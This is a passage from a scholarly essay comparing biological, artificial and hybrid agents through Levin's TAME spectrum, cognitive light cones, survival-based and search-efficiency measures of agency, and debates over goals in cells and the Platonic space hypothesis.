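Treating a pair as one agent helps explain what the pair does, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. People usually hold someone responsible for a harm when that person could have foreseen and prevented it, and the members of a pair can differ greatly in their ability to do either. If the speech implant produces an insult the man never meant, he bears at least some responsibility if he reads it and then sends it, but not if the system speaks it aloud before he can stop it.

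A copilot makes this harder to judge because it acts on a guess about the user's goal. Suppose a robotic arm reaches for a cup and spills hot coffee on someone, when the user may have wanted only to pick up a pen. Responsibility would depend on whether the user could have stopped the arm in time, and whether the designers had given the copilot more authority than the accuracy of its guesses justified. A record of the brain signals, the copilot's inference and any attempt to override it would help establish who was responsible.

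The person harmed by a chatbot conversation may also be the one least able to correct it. The company chooses the model and can test it on long conversations, so it has a duty to the user even when the user makes mistakes. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal organizations filed seven such claims against OpenAI in US courts in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. If a chatbot became part of its user's mind, the company could try to describe the chatbot's failures as the user's own. But Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. By that reasoning, a company that controls part of someone's mind would owe that person more care.

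## How can agents this different be compared?

People usually compare animals by giving them tasks, but a task that suits a dog may make no sense for a xenobot or a chatbot. Doctor and colleagues point out that most measures of intelligence fit only one type of subject, such as people or rats. Even an octopus and a dog are hard to compare, because their bodies and surroundings differ so much. Levin and his co-authors have therefore proposed several measures meant to work for any agent. Each measures something different, so the same AI program can score near the top on one and zero on another.

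### The spectrum of persuadability

In his framework TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere), Levin orders systems by the kind of intervention that changes their behavior most efficiently. An efficient intervention gives a lot of prediction and control for little effort and knowledge. His diagram has four main examples, one of which is a trained animal, such as a dog.

| System | Efficient way to change its behavior | What someone has to know |
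|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Alter its parts | How the mechanism works, in detail |
| Thermostat | Change its setpoint | How to read and reset the setpoint, but not how the heating works |
| Dog | Train it with rewards and punishments | What the dog likes and dislikes, but not how its brain learns |
| Person | Give reasons | How to communicate, and what the person might find convincing |

Toward the bottom of the table, people need to know less about the inside of the system because the system itself controls more of the steps that produce the result. For example, trainers have taught pigeons to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Levin does not expect anyone alive today to get the same result by controlling individual neurons in a pigeon's brain.

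The same test can show that a system does not need a mental description. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but supposing that it knows which to do adds nothing, because ordinary physics already predicts its behavior.

Levin wants scientists to find a system's place on the spectrum by trying different tools on it. In computer models, some networks of genes learn to associate two stimuli, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. Training can therefore change how these networks behave, whereas most biologists would expect to have to alter the genes or their connections. If the networks in real cells can learn this way too, doctors might be able to change a patient's response to a drug just by timing the doses.

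Every tool in the table works on a current AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Engineers can edit its internal connections, give it a goal or train it with rewards, and users can often change its plan by pointing out a problem. Because a sentence takes far less effort than the other tools, the agent falls near the human end on the efficiency test.

Levin wrote in 2022 that modern machines were increasingly moving toward the human end, but a system there has to understand an argument and be moved by it, not just react to a signal. One way to test this would be to give an AI agent good and bad arguments for changing its plan, all worded with equal confidence. If it changed its plan for both, it would be responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning. An argument can change a person's values for life, while its effect on a language model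 usually ends with the conversation unless someone stores it or uses it in training.

A system's position depends on which behavior someone wants to change. Reasons may be the best way to change how a person votes, but a hot stove will make the same person pull back a hand faster. The position also depends on who is trying to change the behavior. A stranger who speaks another language is as open to reason as anyone else, but a visitor who doesn't speak it may have to rely on gestures and gifts. Levin and Resnik accept this and say that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer. A low position may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right tool yet.

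Different parts of a hybrid can also belong at different points on the spectrum. Engineers can steer a cockroach by sending signals to its antennae, but to change how the electronics on its back behave, they have to change the code or wiring. They can retrain the decoder of a speech implant, but they have to persuade the man who uses it. For hybrids, the spectrum is therefore more useful for deciding how to treat each part than for scoring the whole.

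### The cognitive light cone

The cognitive light cone compares the size of the goals that agents can pursue. Levin draws it on a graph, with time running up the page and all three dimensions of space reduced to one horizontal line. The agent sits at the center, and a shape around it covers the places and times that its goals can concern. The shape is widest at the present. It narrows toward the past because memory becomes less reliable, and toward the future because prediction does. (A physicist's light cone does the opposite, starting from a point at the present and widening.)

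For a bacterium swimming toward sugar, this cone is tiny. The bacterium compares the sugar level around it with the level a few seconds earlier, and tends to keep going if it has risen. Its cone would extend roughly a few seconds into the past, hardly at all into the future, and a fraction of a millimeter to each side.

Someone who works to limit climate change has a goal that covers the whole planet, and may use records from past centuries to influence future centuries. Levin considers it an important transition when an agent can work toward something that will happen after its own death. A rat can remember and plan, but it cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two months.

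A person's cone can also shrink temporarily. Levin describes someone who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys, because when they get up hungry at midnight, they will care more about eating now than about their long-term health.

Levin has defined the boundary of the cone in two ways. When he introduced it in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he based it on the distance within which an agent can measure conditions and try to change them. In his 2022 paper on TAME, he wrote that the cone shows only the scale of the events an agent cares about, not the range of its senses or actions. An AI agent with an internet connection can collect data from most of the world and send messages almost anywhere. Its cone is therefore already close to planetary under the 2019 definition, but under the 2022 definition it would be that large only if the agent had goals of that size.

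It is hard to say when an AI agent has such a goal, because anyone can type "end poverty by 2100" into a chat window. Even a thermostat could have a setpoint for the whole planet, if an engineer made it turn on a heater whenever the Earth's average temperature fell below 14°C. Few people would give that thermostat the same cone as a climate campaigner. Its failure to warm the planet cannot be the reason, since Levin and Resnik say an agent can pursue a goal it cannot reach.

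The thermostat lacks flexibility, because it would keep turning on the same heater even if this never worked. Levin and Resnik, borrowing from the psychologist William James, consider a system intelligent to the extent that it can reach the same goal in more than one way. A fair test of an AI agent would therefore block its first plan and check whether it finds another that still serves the distant goal, and whether it can keep doing so for months.

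The campaigner's cone is larger than the bacterium's because it contains it. When neither cone contains the other, it is not clear which is larger. For example, one person may care about a single village for the next century, while another cares about the whole world for the next week. To rank their cones by size, we would have to decide how many kilometers count as much as a year.

In a hybrid, it also matters whose goal we measure. When a cockroach carries sensors through a collapsed building, its own goals concern things like nearby food and shelter. Finding survivors is the goal of the operators, or of the whole system of insects, electronics and people.

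### Agency as a stake in survival

A system can respond to reasons and pursue large goals even if nothing it does affects its survival. Solé and colleagues, who tie agency to self-preservation, propose a formula for how much a system's choices affect its survival.

The formula starts with viability, *V*, which measures how far a system is from losing its organization, for example by running out of energy or suffering damage that it cannot repair. *V* depends on the state of the system, *x*, and the state of its environment, *E*. The system's policy, *π*, gives the probability of each action in each situation. *J*(*π*) is the total viability the system can expect to accumulate between now and some later time *T* if it follows that policy:

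*J*(*π*) = expected value of ∫ *V*(*x*, *E*) d*t*, from time 0 to *T*

The integral adds up viability over time, so a system that stays far from danger for longer has a higher *J*. Agency is how steeply *J* changes when the policy changes:

agency = |∂*J* / ∂*π*|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so only the size of the effect counts.

An invented example with a single decision shows how this works. A cell gets food with probability 0.9 if it moves toward it and 0.2 if it does not. Let *V* be 1 if the cell gets food and 0 if it doesn't, and let *π* be the probability that it moves. Then:

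*J* = 0.9*π* + 0.2(1 − *π*) = 0.2 + 0.7*π*

If *π* rises by 0.1, the cell's chance of getting food rises by 0.07, so its agency is 0.7. A program that its owner keeps running whatever it does has an agency of 0, because *J* is the same for every policy. This matches Solé and colleagues' explanation that today's artificial systems have low agency because people can copy, pause, reset or restart them without any intrinsic loss.

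But suppose the owner starts shutting the program down for poor performance. It stays on with probability 0.95 after a good answer and 0.1 after a bad one. If *π* is now the probability of a good answer, *J* is 0.1 + 0.85*π*. The program's agency is 0.85, higher than the cell's, although nothing inside the program has changed.

Solé and colleagues could reply that turning off a program does not destroy its organization, because its files still exist. That reply fails if the owner deletes the files. They could also reply that an organism survives by maintaining itself, whereas the program's survival depends on a rule someone else imposed. They make a similar distinction when they call the agency of artificial systems "derived rather than intrinsic", but the formula has no term for this distinction.

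Under this formula, the game moves of living neurons can also have zero agency. A CL1 supplies its neurons with nutrients whether they play well or badly, so their moves do not affect their survival. A laboratory could give the moves a high agency score by feeding the culture less after a bad game. A patient in intensive care might also score close to 0, even if the patient can think clearly, because machines and nurses do most of the work of keeping the patient alive.

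The score also depends on what counts as viability. Solé and colleagues treat Ashby's homeostat as an early example of agency. The homeostat's ability to change its own connections matters a great deal if viability means keeping its magnets near the center, but hardly matters if viability means staying intact, because a homeostat with a magnet out of place is still a working machine.

The formula measures how much is at stake, not how well the system chooses. In the example, agency is 0.7 whether the cell always moves toward food or never does. The formula can even fail to measure what is at stake. For example, if an animal spends a share *π* of its time eating and the rest drinking, *J* might be 4*π*(1 − *π*). The animal dies if it only eats or only drinks, and does best when it divides its time equally. The curve is flat at that point, so an animal that makes the best choice has an agency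 of 0.

Comparing the best policy with the worst would avoid this problem. The animal would then score 1, while the cell would stay at 0.7 and the program that always keeps running would stay at 0. Researchers would also need a common scale for viability to compare real systems, because multiplying *V* by ten multiplies agency by ten.

### How much better than chance?

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of skill. They treat intelligence as the ability to find a solution without trying everything, and define search efficiency, *K*, as:

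*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

Here *τ*_agent is the average amount of a resource, such as energy or time, that the agent uses to reach its goal, and *τ*_blind is the average amount used by a random search of the same possibilities. Both of their worked examples use time. A *K* of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means it does ten times better.

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that anyone calculating *K* must first describe five parts of the problem: the states the system can be in, the operations that turn one state into another, the constraints that rule out some moves, a score for how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look.

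#### An amoeba following a signal

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls toward a chemical signal. It has to travel 100 micrometers, about ten times its own length. A cell wandering at random diffuses at about 35 square micrometers per minute, so it would take roughly 100² / 35 = 286 minutes, or about 17,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the amoeba's actual time as about 100 seconds. *K* is therefore log₁₀(17,000 / 100), or about 2.2, which means the amoeba is about 170 times as fast as random wandering.

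The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula for a random walk would halve the blind time and lower *K* by 0.3. The 100-second figure also looks too short. They report elsewhere that the amoeba extends a temporary foot about 3 micrometers long roughly every 15 seconds. If each one carried the cell forward by its full length, the trip would take 500 seconds and *K* would be about 1.5.

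The blind time could also be much longer than 17,000 seconds if the cell had to hit one small patch of food by luck. That figure is roughly how long a cell takes to wander 100 micrometers in any direction.

#### A flatworm growing a new head

The choice of problem matters much more in the second example. When researchers put flatworms in water containing barium chloride, most of the worms lose their heads. Within 37 days they grow new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones.

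Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right set of ten genes among these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such sets. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took about 3.2 million seconds, so *K* is about 21.

They describe this estimate as very conservative, but nobody knows how many genes actually had to change. The same calculation gives very different results with other assumptions:

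| Genes that must change | Genes to choose from | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,700 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21 |
| 10 | 138,000 | 38 |

With two genes, the blind search would take about 46 days, so the worm would barely beat chance. The last row uses all the worm's listed gene sequences instead of only those that changed. *K* would also fall if more than one set of genes could solve the problem. A million solutions, for example, would lower it by about six points.

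Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is "only as good as the null model", the random search used as the baseline. They see an advantage in the measure because researchers who use it must state such assumptions openly. That is a good reason to use *K* to compare two systems facing the same well-defined problem, but a poor reason to rank a worm above an amoeba.

#### Physics, task size and hybrids

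A random baseline can give high scores to ordinary physical processes. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. If it has 100 links that can each take three positions, it has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying ten trillion a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, yet many proteins fold within a second. That gives a *K* of about 35, well above the flatworm's 21. Forces between the protein's parts pull it toward the right shape, so it does not have to try them all.

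Researchers could include those forces in the description of the problem, which would lower *K* toward 0. But the chemistry of the worm's cells may also favor some genes over others, and including that would lower the worm's score too. Levin, who finds a minimal kind of goal-directedness throughout physics, might accept the protein as a simple problem-solver. Anyone who wants to use *K* to distinguish intelligence from chemistry would need another criterion.

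Chis-Ciure and Levin say that *K* corrects for task difficulty, but it can still rise with problem size. For example, a program that finds a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving the list needs about 10 steps for a thousand names and 20 for a million. Random guessing needs about a thousand steps and a million steps. The same program therefore has a *K* of 2 on the short list and 4.7 on the long one.

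For hybrids, the most useful baseline replaces only the living part. Zhou and colleagues, for example, compared neural cultures with simulated random spikes and kept the rest of the system the same. If a culture found food in half as many steps as the random spikes did, its *K* would be 0.3. We would learn more about the neurons from that small value than from a large one that also included the effect of the surrounding software.

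### Maps with empty regions

Solé and colleagues also compare systems by placing them on maps they call cognition spaces. Biologists have long used similar maps for bodies. In the 1960s, the paleontologist David Raup described coiled shells with a few measurable numbers, such as how quickly the coil widens, and found that real shells fill only part of the possible range. The missing shells might be impossible or useless, or they might never have evolved.

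The basal space is mainly for systems without a nervous system. Its three dimensions are the complexity of a system's spatial organization, the complexity of its information processing, and how much development contributes to producing the system. The space includes bacteria, slime molds, xenobots, organoids and hybrots. Neurons on a chip and a tiny worm with a simple nervous system help mark its limits.

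Large parts of this space are empty, though Solé and colleagues do not think the missing systems are impossible. Evolution builds on what already exists and favors designs that save energy and suit a particular way of life, so many combinations have never evolved. Researchers also prefer familiar materials and systems that change at convenient speeds. Hybrids could fill some of the empty space, because engineers can place living tissue in surroundings it would never encounter in nature.

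The neural space covers animals with nervous systems, robots and software. Its dimensions are individual agency, complexity of interactions between agents, and overall computational complexity. An ant colony combines fairly simple individuals with dense interactions. Honeybees have more individual agency because each bee can learn and remember. People have high agency, while artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency.

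This leaves a large gap along the agency dimension. Solé and colleagues suggest looking for hybrids to fill it, but the ones they describe have serious limits. Robots controlled by neural cultures depend on fragile tissue that can do only a few things. Plantoids, machines modeled on plants, do not learn and follow growth rules that people set in advance. More generally, engineers have built little that can develop and regenerate as an organism does, surviving while its parts are replaced.

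Part of the gap comes from the definition of agency. Levin and Resnik count a home thermostat as an agent and say computer programs can be agents too. Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, require self-maintenance, so the same programs rank low in agency by their definition.

Unlike Raup's map of shells, neither space has a scale. Solé and colleagues place systems relative to one another by judgment and do not use their agency formula to calculate any of the positions. The maps therefore show which systems rank higher or lower, but not by how much. Stretching or squeezing an axis would change the width of a gap, and systems that the researchers left out might fill some of the empty space. It is safer to rely on missing combinations than on the width of gaps. For example, no artificial system combines the computing ability of modern AI with the agency of an animal.

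These gaps count against the idea that existing agents form a smooth series. Solé and colleagues contrast their clusters with the view that complexity is a continuum, but the first principle of Levin's TAME is a continuum without sharp lines. The two positions are compatible if TAME describes what engineers could build and the maps describe what exists now. Supporting TAME would then require evidence that engineers can build the missing intermediates.

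Hybrids could provide that evidence. Suppose engineers built a series of robots, each with more responsibility than the last for keeping its own living tissue alive. If the robots' abilities changed gradually along the series, the gap would look like an accident of history. If they barely changed until one crucial part was in place, the gap would look more like a threshold.

### One line, many dimensions or distinct kinds

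The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligences can't be ranked fairly along a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and anyone calculating an overall score has to decide how much weight to give each one.

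Suppose one system scores 9 for language and 2 for movement, while another scores 3 and 8. If language counts for 70% of the total, the first system wins by 6.9 to 4.5. If movement counts for 70%, the second wins by 6.5 to 4.1. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to choose between such weights. People tend to favor tasks that people do well, which is as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our inability to communicate by echolocation.

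This argument still allows some rankings. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A single score would also be informative if a system's performance on one task predicted its performance on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such connections are weak across species. Researchers could test whether they are also weak across hybrids and AI systems by giving many of them the same wide range of tasks.

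Levin uses the degree of cognition as shorthand for the shape and size of a system's capacities in a space with many dimensions, and he does not mean his line from clock to person as a ranking either. The line is still useful for the narrower question of how to change a particular behavior.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how familiar an intelligence is to us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it works in a similar way. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on image-recognition programs, which can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice. The programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, so their mistakes are strange but not random. People also make strange mistakes when they look at optical illusions.

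Hybrids show why it helps to separate inward from outward familiarity. A dish of human neurons is inwardly more familiar than a language model because it is made of the same kind of cells as a human brain. But the language model is outwardly far more familiar because it can hold a conversation.

A profile of separate abilities avoids the problem of weights, but it could still miss important differences in how agents organize their knowledge. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence could differ from people in the distinctions it draws, as well as in what it knows. Tests of planning or reasoning might not reveal those distinctions, because people choose the tasks and decide which answers are correct.

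The alternative is to sort agents into distinct kinds. This is useful when knowing a thing's kind lets us predict much more about it than we needed to know to classify it. A chemist who identifies a metal as gold can look up its density and melting point, but we can infer little else about a car from knowing that it is red. Agents that people cannot copy or restart might form a useful kind if they also turned out to learn differently or take fewer risks. "Hybrid" is a less promising kind, because a steered cockroach and a neural culture that plays Pong have little in common beyond combining living and machine parts.

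## Why are hybrid agents hard to classify?

Two biologists can agree on everything a hybrid does and still disagree about how to classify it. One may think its cells pursue goals, while the other explains their behavior by chemistry alone. They may also disagree about where the hybrid ends and its surroundings begin, or use the word "agent" in different ways. Hybrids are also hard to classify legally because lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for things that are clearly either organisms or machines.

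### Two-headed worms, regrown legs and scrambled faces

Much of the argument about goals in cells concerns planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Without changing any genes, Levin's lab used a chemical to briefly disrupt the electrical signals between a fragment's cells. Some fragments then grew a second head, with eyes and a brain, where the tail should have been. McCormick describes in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* how the researchers cut off both heads and put the rest of the worm in plain water, where it grew two heads again. According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), every later generation also grew two heads until Levin treated the pieces with a different chemical, which made them revert.

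Levin thinks the cells' electrical network stores a target pattern for the body, much as a thermostat stores a setpoint, and that the first chemical rewrote that pattern. The cells still repaired the worm reliably, but they built a different body.

Murugan and colleagues covered an adult frog's leg wound with a gel containing five drugs for the first 24 hours after amputation, and the frog regrew most of the leg over the next 18 months. Levin and Resnik cite this as efficient control, because the researchers supplied a brief trigger and did not direct the cells in detail. But a large effect from a small cause is not enough to show intelligence, since a match can also start a forest fire.

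Tadpoles are a better example than the frog's leg of William James's idea of intelligence, which is reaching the same goal by different means. In a 2012 study that McCormick describes, Levin and two collaborators disrupted the electrical signals in frog embryos, so that eyes, jaws and other parts of the face formed in the wrong places. They then measured 32 points on each face over several months. The misplaced parts moved different distances, sometimes in unusual directions, until they came close to a normal arrangement. If each part had made a fixed series of movements, the faces would have stayed scrambled.

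### Do cells have goals, or is it only useful to say so?

Levin and Resnik treat a mental term as a hypothesis about which tools will work on a system. Someone who says that a worm's tissue remembers a body shape should expect to be able to change what the tissue builds by rewriting that memory, without editing the worm's genes. Experiments can then support or refute the description. Levin and Resnik also ask whether the description leads to new discoveries, though they admit that this can take decades to judge.

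They accept that every such case has a physical mechanism, but they object to assuming that the lowest level always gives the best explanation. In principle, someone could describe a computer entirely with the equations for electric currents, but a programmer fixing an error would learn more from the code. They add that biologists can always find the chemistry after a discovery, but that the language of goals and memories led researchers to these discoveries.

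That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a false idea can inspire a true discovery. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail led him to the ring structure of benzene. A fairer test would be to give two teams the same tissue and budget and have both predict the effects of new treatments. One team would model the tissue's circuits, and the other would treat the tissue as something with memories and goals.

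DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, call the agency perspective theoretically unsound. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports their complaint that explaining an organism's behavior by its agency is circular, much as explaining life by a "vital force" was empty. DiFrisco also argues that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, so its meaning for a cell is unclear. The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always recognized.

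Together, these objections create a dilemma for Levin and Resnik. The claim that tissue has a goal is true but adds little if it means only that the tissue corrects certain disturbances, and the experiments do not yet support a stronger claim. The best answer would be to show that describing tissue in mental terms leads to useful new tools. For example, if doctors could train tissue with rewards, as people train dogs, that would justify the word "learning". Levin and Resnik propose this kind of training, but much of the dispute depends on experiments that nobody has done.

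The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that DiFrisco and Gawne, who criticize her work, misunderstood it. She and her colleagues define agency as a living system's ability to regulate itself in ways that help it persist. They treat it as a physical outcome of natural processes that involves no conscious desire. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball agrees that it would take strong proof to show that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose a broad target.

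DiFrisco's own account of goals does not easily fit the two-headed worm. He says that goal-directedness evolved by natural selection, and that a behavior's goal is whatever aspect of fitness it serves. But the worm's cells rebuild two heads after every cut, and there is no reason to think that selection ever favored two heads. To predict what the cells will build, a biologist has to know the worm's present electrical state as well as its evolutionary history. This is a problem for explaining goals by selection alone, but not for mechanistic explanations, since an electrical state is a mechanism too.

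#### How far should the words stretch?

Levin and Resnik answer the complaint about meaning with a list of 26 traits associated with intelligence, from persistence to morality. They require at least persistence and plasticity, which a thermostat has and a piece of granite lacks, and they deny that all matter is intelligent. Levin was less careful when he told McCormick, "There is no dead matter!" The larger problem is that a biologist who calls tissue intelligent may mean only two of the 26 traits, while a listener imagines 20. Naming the intended traits would prevent most of this confusion.

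In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position. They think goal-based explanations can be useful shorthand, as long as physics and chemistry could in principle explain the same thing. They warn that the shorthand can mislead, as it did when biologists believed that worker bees exist to serve their queen and missed that the workers collectively control her. Levin has accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of talking about goals. Bourrat and Barron reply that "teleophilia", seeing goals everywhere, does at least as much harm.

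One proposed test of whether a living thing is a candidate for having goals is to imagine moving it to a random place in its normal surroundings. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there, it is a candidate. If it survives only when someone fits it back into a particular position in a larger system, any goals belong to that larger system. Most organisms and many cells pass. Genes, organs and most tissues fail, as do organoids, which would die almost anywhere in a laboratory outside their own carefully controlled dish.

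The test separates Levin's two most famous examples. A piece of flatworm can survive in water and become a whole worm, so it is a reasonable candidate for having its own goals. The stump of a frog's leg would die if separated from the frog, so the goal of regrowing the leg would belong to the frog. But the test measures independence, and something can pursue a goal without being independent. A worker bee cannot found a new colony by herself, but she still searches for flowers. So failing the test is a reason to look at the larger system, but it does not prove that the part has no goals.

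### The Platonic space hypothesis

Evolution shaped frog cells for life inside a frog, yet they can also form a swimming xenobot. To explain this, Levin proposes in *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2026) that bodies express patterns from a non-physical "Platonic space", named after Plato, who held that perfect forms exist independently of material things.

The idea starts from mathematics. Nobody can arrange 13 eggs in a rectangle with more than one row, because 13 is a prime number. This fact limits what a person or a bird can do with the eggs, but no gene or force made 13 prime. Levin proposes that:

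- such patterns range from static facts about numbers to active patterns, some of which are minds;
- a mind is related to its body as a mathematical fact is related to the physical things it shapes;
- machines and hybrids can express these patterns just as organisms can.

In passages that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 474*, Levin calls bodies "interfaces" through which the patterns enter the physical world.

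The step from numbers to minds is the weakest part of the argument. Because 13 is prime, certain arrangements of 13 eggs are impossible, but this fact does not cause any egg to move. A mind is supposed to notice things, choose and act, and Levin would need to explain how a pattern outside the physical world could do any of this. It is also unclear what experiment would have a different result if the patterns were part of the physical world.

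In *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), Levin wrote that he had thought about the limits of physical explanation for more than 40 years but began discussing them publicly only in 2025, when he believed they could guide new research. According to Quanta Magazine, he said this position had "by far generated the most pushback" of all his unpopular ones. The biologist Jerry Coyne praised Levin's earlier work on left-right asymmetry in animals. But in *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology* (2026), he said that Levin had now "jumped the rails" with a quasi-mystical explanation, and that it was unclear how the Platonic realm was supposed to operate.

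In *Разум существует за пределами материи. Биолог выдвинул гипотезу, бросающую вызов современной науке*, Antipov (2026) reports an evolutionary explanation from Sara Walker, a physicist and biologist who has worked with Levin. She suggests that cells in unusual surroundings may switch on genes inherited from distant ancestors, and that new combinations of active genes could give the cells abilities nobody has seen before. She explains Levin's sorting algorithms in a similar way. When researchers fixed some numbers in place, the algorithm sometimes made a list less orderly before making further progress. Walker points out that simple instructions can produce surprising results when a computer repeats them many times. Her account of the cells has the advantage that biologists can test it by blocking the ancient genes and checking whether the new abilities disappear.

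In *Conversation with David Resnik*, Levin says he cannot disprove the view that these abilities are just regularities of the physical world. He finds that view "defeatist" because it treats the abilities as a random collection of surprises, whereas a structured space could be studied systematically. Resnik points out that mathematical patterns could be part of the physical world. That seems right, and it removes much of Levin's reason for adding another realm. Chemists, for example, found an order among the elements and used it to predict new ones without supposing that the order came from outside nature.

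The rest of Levin's framework does not depend on the Platonic hypothesis. Someone can rewrite a flatworm's electrical pattern, place systems on the spectrum of persuadability or argue for the fair treatment of hybrids without taking a position on it. In February 2026, Levin and Resnik described their approach as compatible with scientific materialism, whereas the September paper openly argues for a non-physical account of mind. A reader can therefore accept the earlier paper and reject the later one. That reader would lose one additional argument for expecting minds in machines.

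### Where does a xenobot end?

Solé and colleagues include the xenobots' human designers and their software in one extended system. Ashby included the trainer in his experiment as part of the system because some of the feedback passed through the trainer. The same test can be used to decide when to include designers and software.

A swimming xenobot has no effect on the algorithm that helped design it, and switching off the computer that ran it would not change the xenobot's path. The system that swims is therefore just the xenobot in its water. To replicate over several generations, xenobots need researchers to supply cells and move the offspring, so the system that keeps replicating includes the researchers. The design process was a still larger loop of people, software and tissue, in which people revised the simulation after its first designs moved unrealistically.

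A xenobot has different boundaries for different activities. Bourrat and Barron's test gives a similar result, because a xenobot can survive for a while in a random part of its dish but cannot keep replicating without help. They warn against crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. Saying that xenobots "want" to reproduce may be an example of this mistake.

Levin and Resnik count a group of parts as one agent to the extent that the parts work together toward a group goal that differs in scale or kind from the parts' own goals. The extended xenobot system does not clearly meet this standard, because its goal is to produce better xenobots, and its human members already had that goal.

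Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) emphasize where goals come from. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, they argue that a machine's apparent agency reflects that of the people who made it. Its makers matter when we ask who is responsible for the machine, but they are not always part of what it is doing now. For example, a guard dog trained to chase burglars will still chase them after its trainer has died.

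A more mathematical approach uses a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, report doubts about whether this works for changing systems with porous borders. In a CL1, for example, signals enter and leave the neurons through the electrodes, but food and waste take another route, so the blanket has to include the plumbing too. Gardner and Baulin suspect that people look for such borders partly because they naturally see the world as a collection of separate objects.

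### Attempts to agree on words

Researchers who agree on a hybrid agent's boundary may still describe what is inside it differently. Gardner and Baulin reserve "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only organisms. They call AI systems that only appear to have agency "agentic". A cockroach with an electronic backpack has one part of each kind, and their scheme has no obvious category for the combined system. They also note that some formal definitions of an agent are so broad that a soap bubble might qualify.

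In *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) invite researchers to agree on a shared vocabulary. They mention a survey from more than 15 years earlier that found at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They argue that redefining every term in each paper is impractical, and that a different glossary in each paper would burden readers.

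They want authors to say whether they are using a word empirically, for something measurable, or qualitatively, for something subjective. "Learning" can be empirical because researchers can measure a change in behavior. "Phenomenal consciousness", what an experience feels like from the inside, is usually qualitative because nobody has a reliable measure of it. This label could have helped with DishBrain, whose critics objected when Kagan's team called cultured neurons sentient.

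Kagan and colleagues proposed that experts agree on definitions through a modified Delphi method, in which they answer the same questions in several rounds. The experts first answer a survey anonymously, which makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate. The organizers then group similar answers and send back a summary, and the experts can revise their views. If they still disagree about a term after several rounds, a weighted majority vote decides.

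The vote is the least convincing part of the plan. Kagan and colleagues do not explain how they would set the weights, and a majority can choose a definition without persuading anyone who rejects it. They also suggest starting from definitions drafted by a language model, to avoid any one person's bias. But a model trained on the existing literature is likely to repeat its most common usage, including its confusions. Kagan and Mahlis work for Cortical Labs, which could benefit from a generous definition of intelligence, so it matters that outsiders take part. The project does not seem to have published an agreed vocabulary yet. In 2026 Levin published one paper that counts a thermostat as an agent and another that does not.

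"Life" is no easier to define. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked experts from many fields to define life and used language models to group similar definitions. One group of nine, which includes Solé, describes life mainly in terms of information and does not limit it to carbon. Another group of 15, which includes Soto, emphasizes self-maintenance and agency. A third describes life as composed of living cells and their constructs, which is circular. A computer program that copied and improved itself might count as alive under the first group's description but not the third's, which a xenobot could easily meet.

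GPT-4o wrote a "consensus" definition for each group, but these definitions overstate how much the members agreed. The one for the group of 15 includes reproduction and the use of energy, although only eight members mentioned reproduction and only six mentioned energy. A xenobot that cannot replicate would fail this definition, but it might meet those of the seven experts who did not mention reproduction. The comparison is more useful for showing where the experts disagree than for providing definitions.

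### Two hybrids under European law

Courts cannot wait for scientists to agree, so which rules apply depends on the wording of existing laws. In the European Union, for example, the results can be uneven for a CL1 containing human neurons and a xenobot made from unmodified frog cells.

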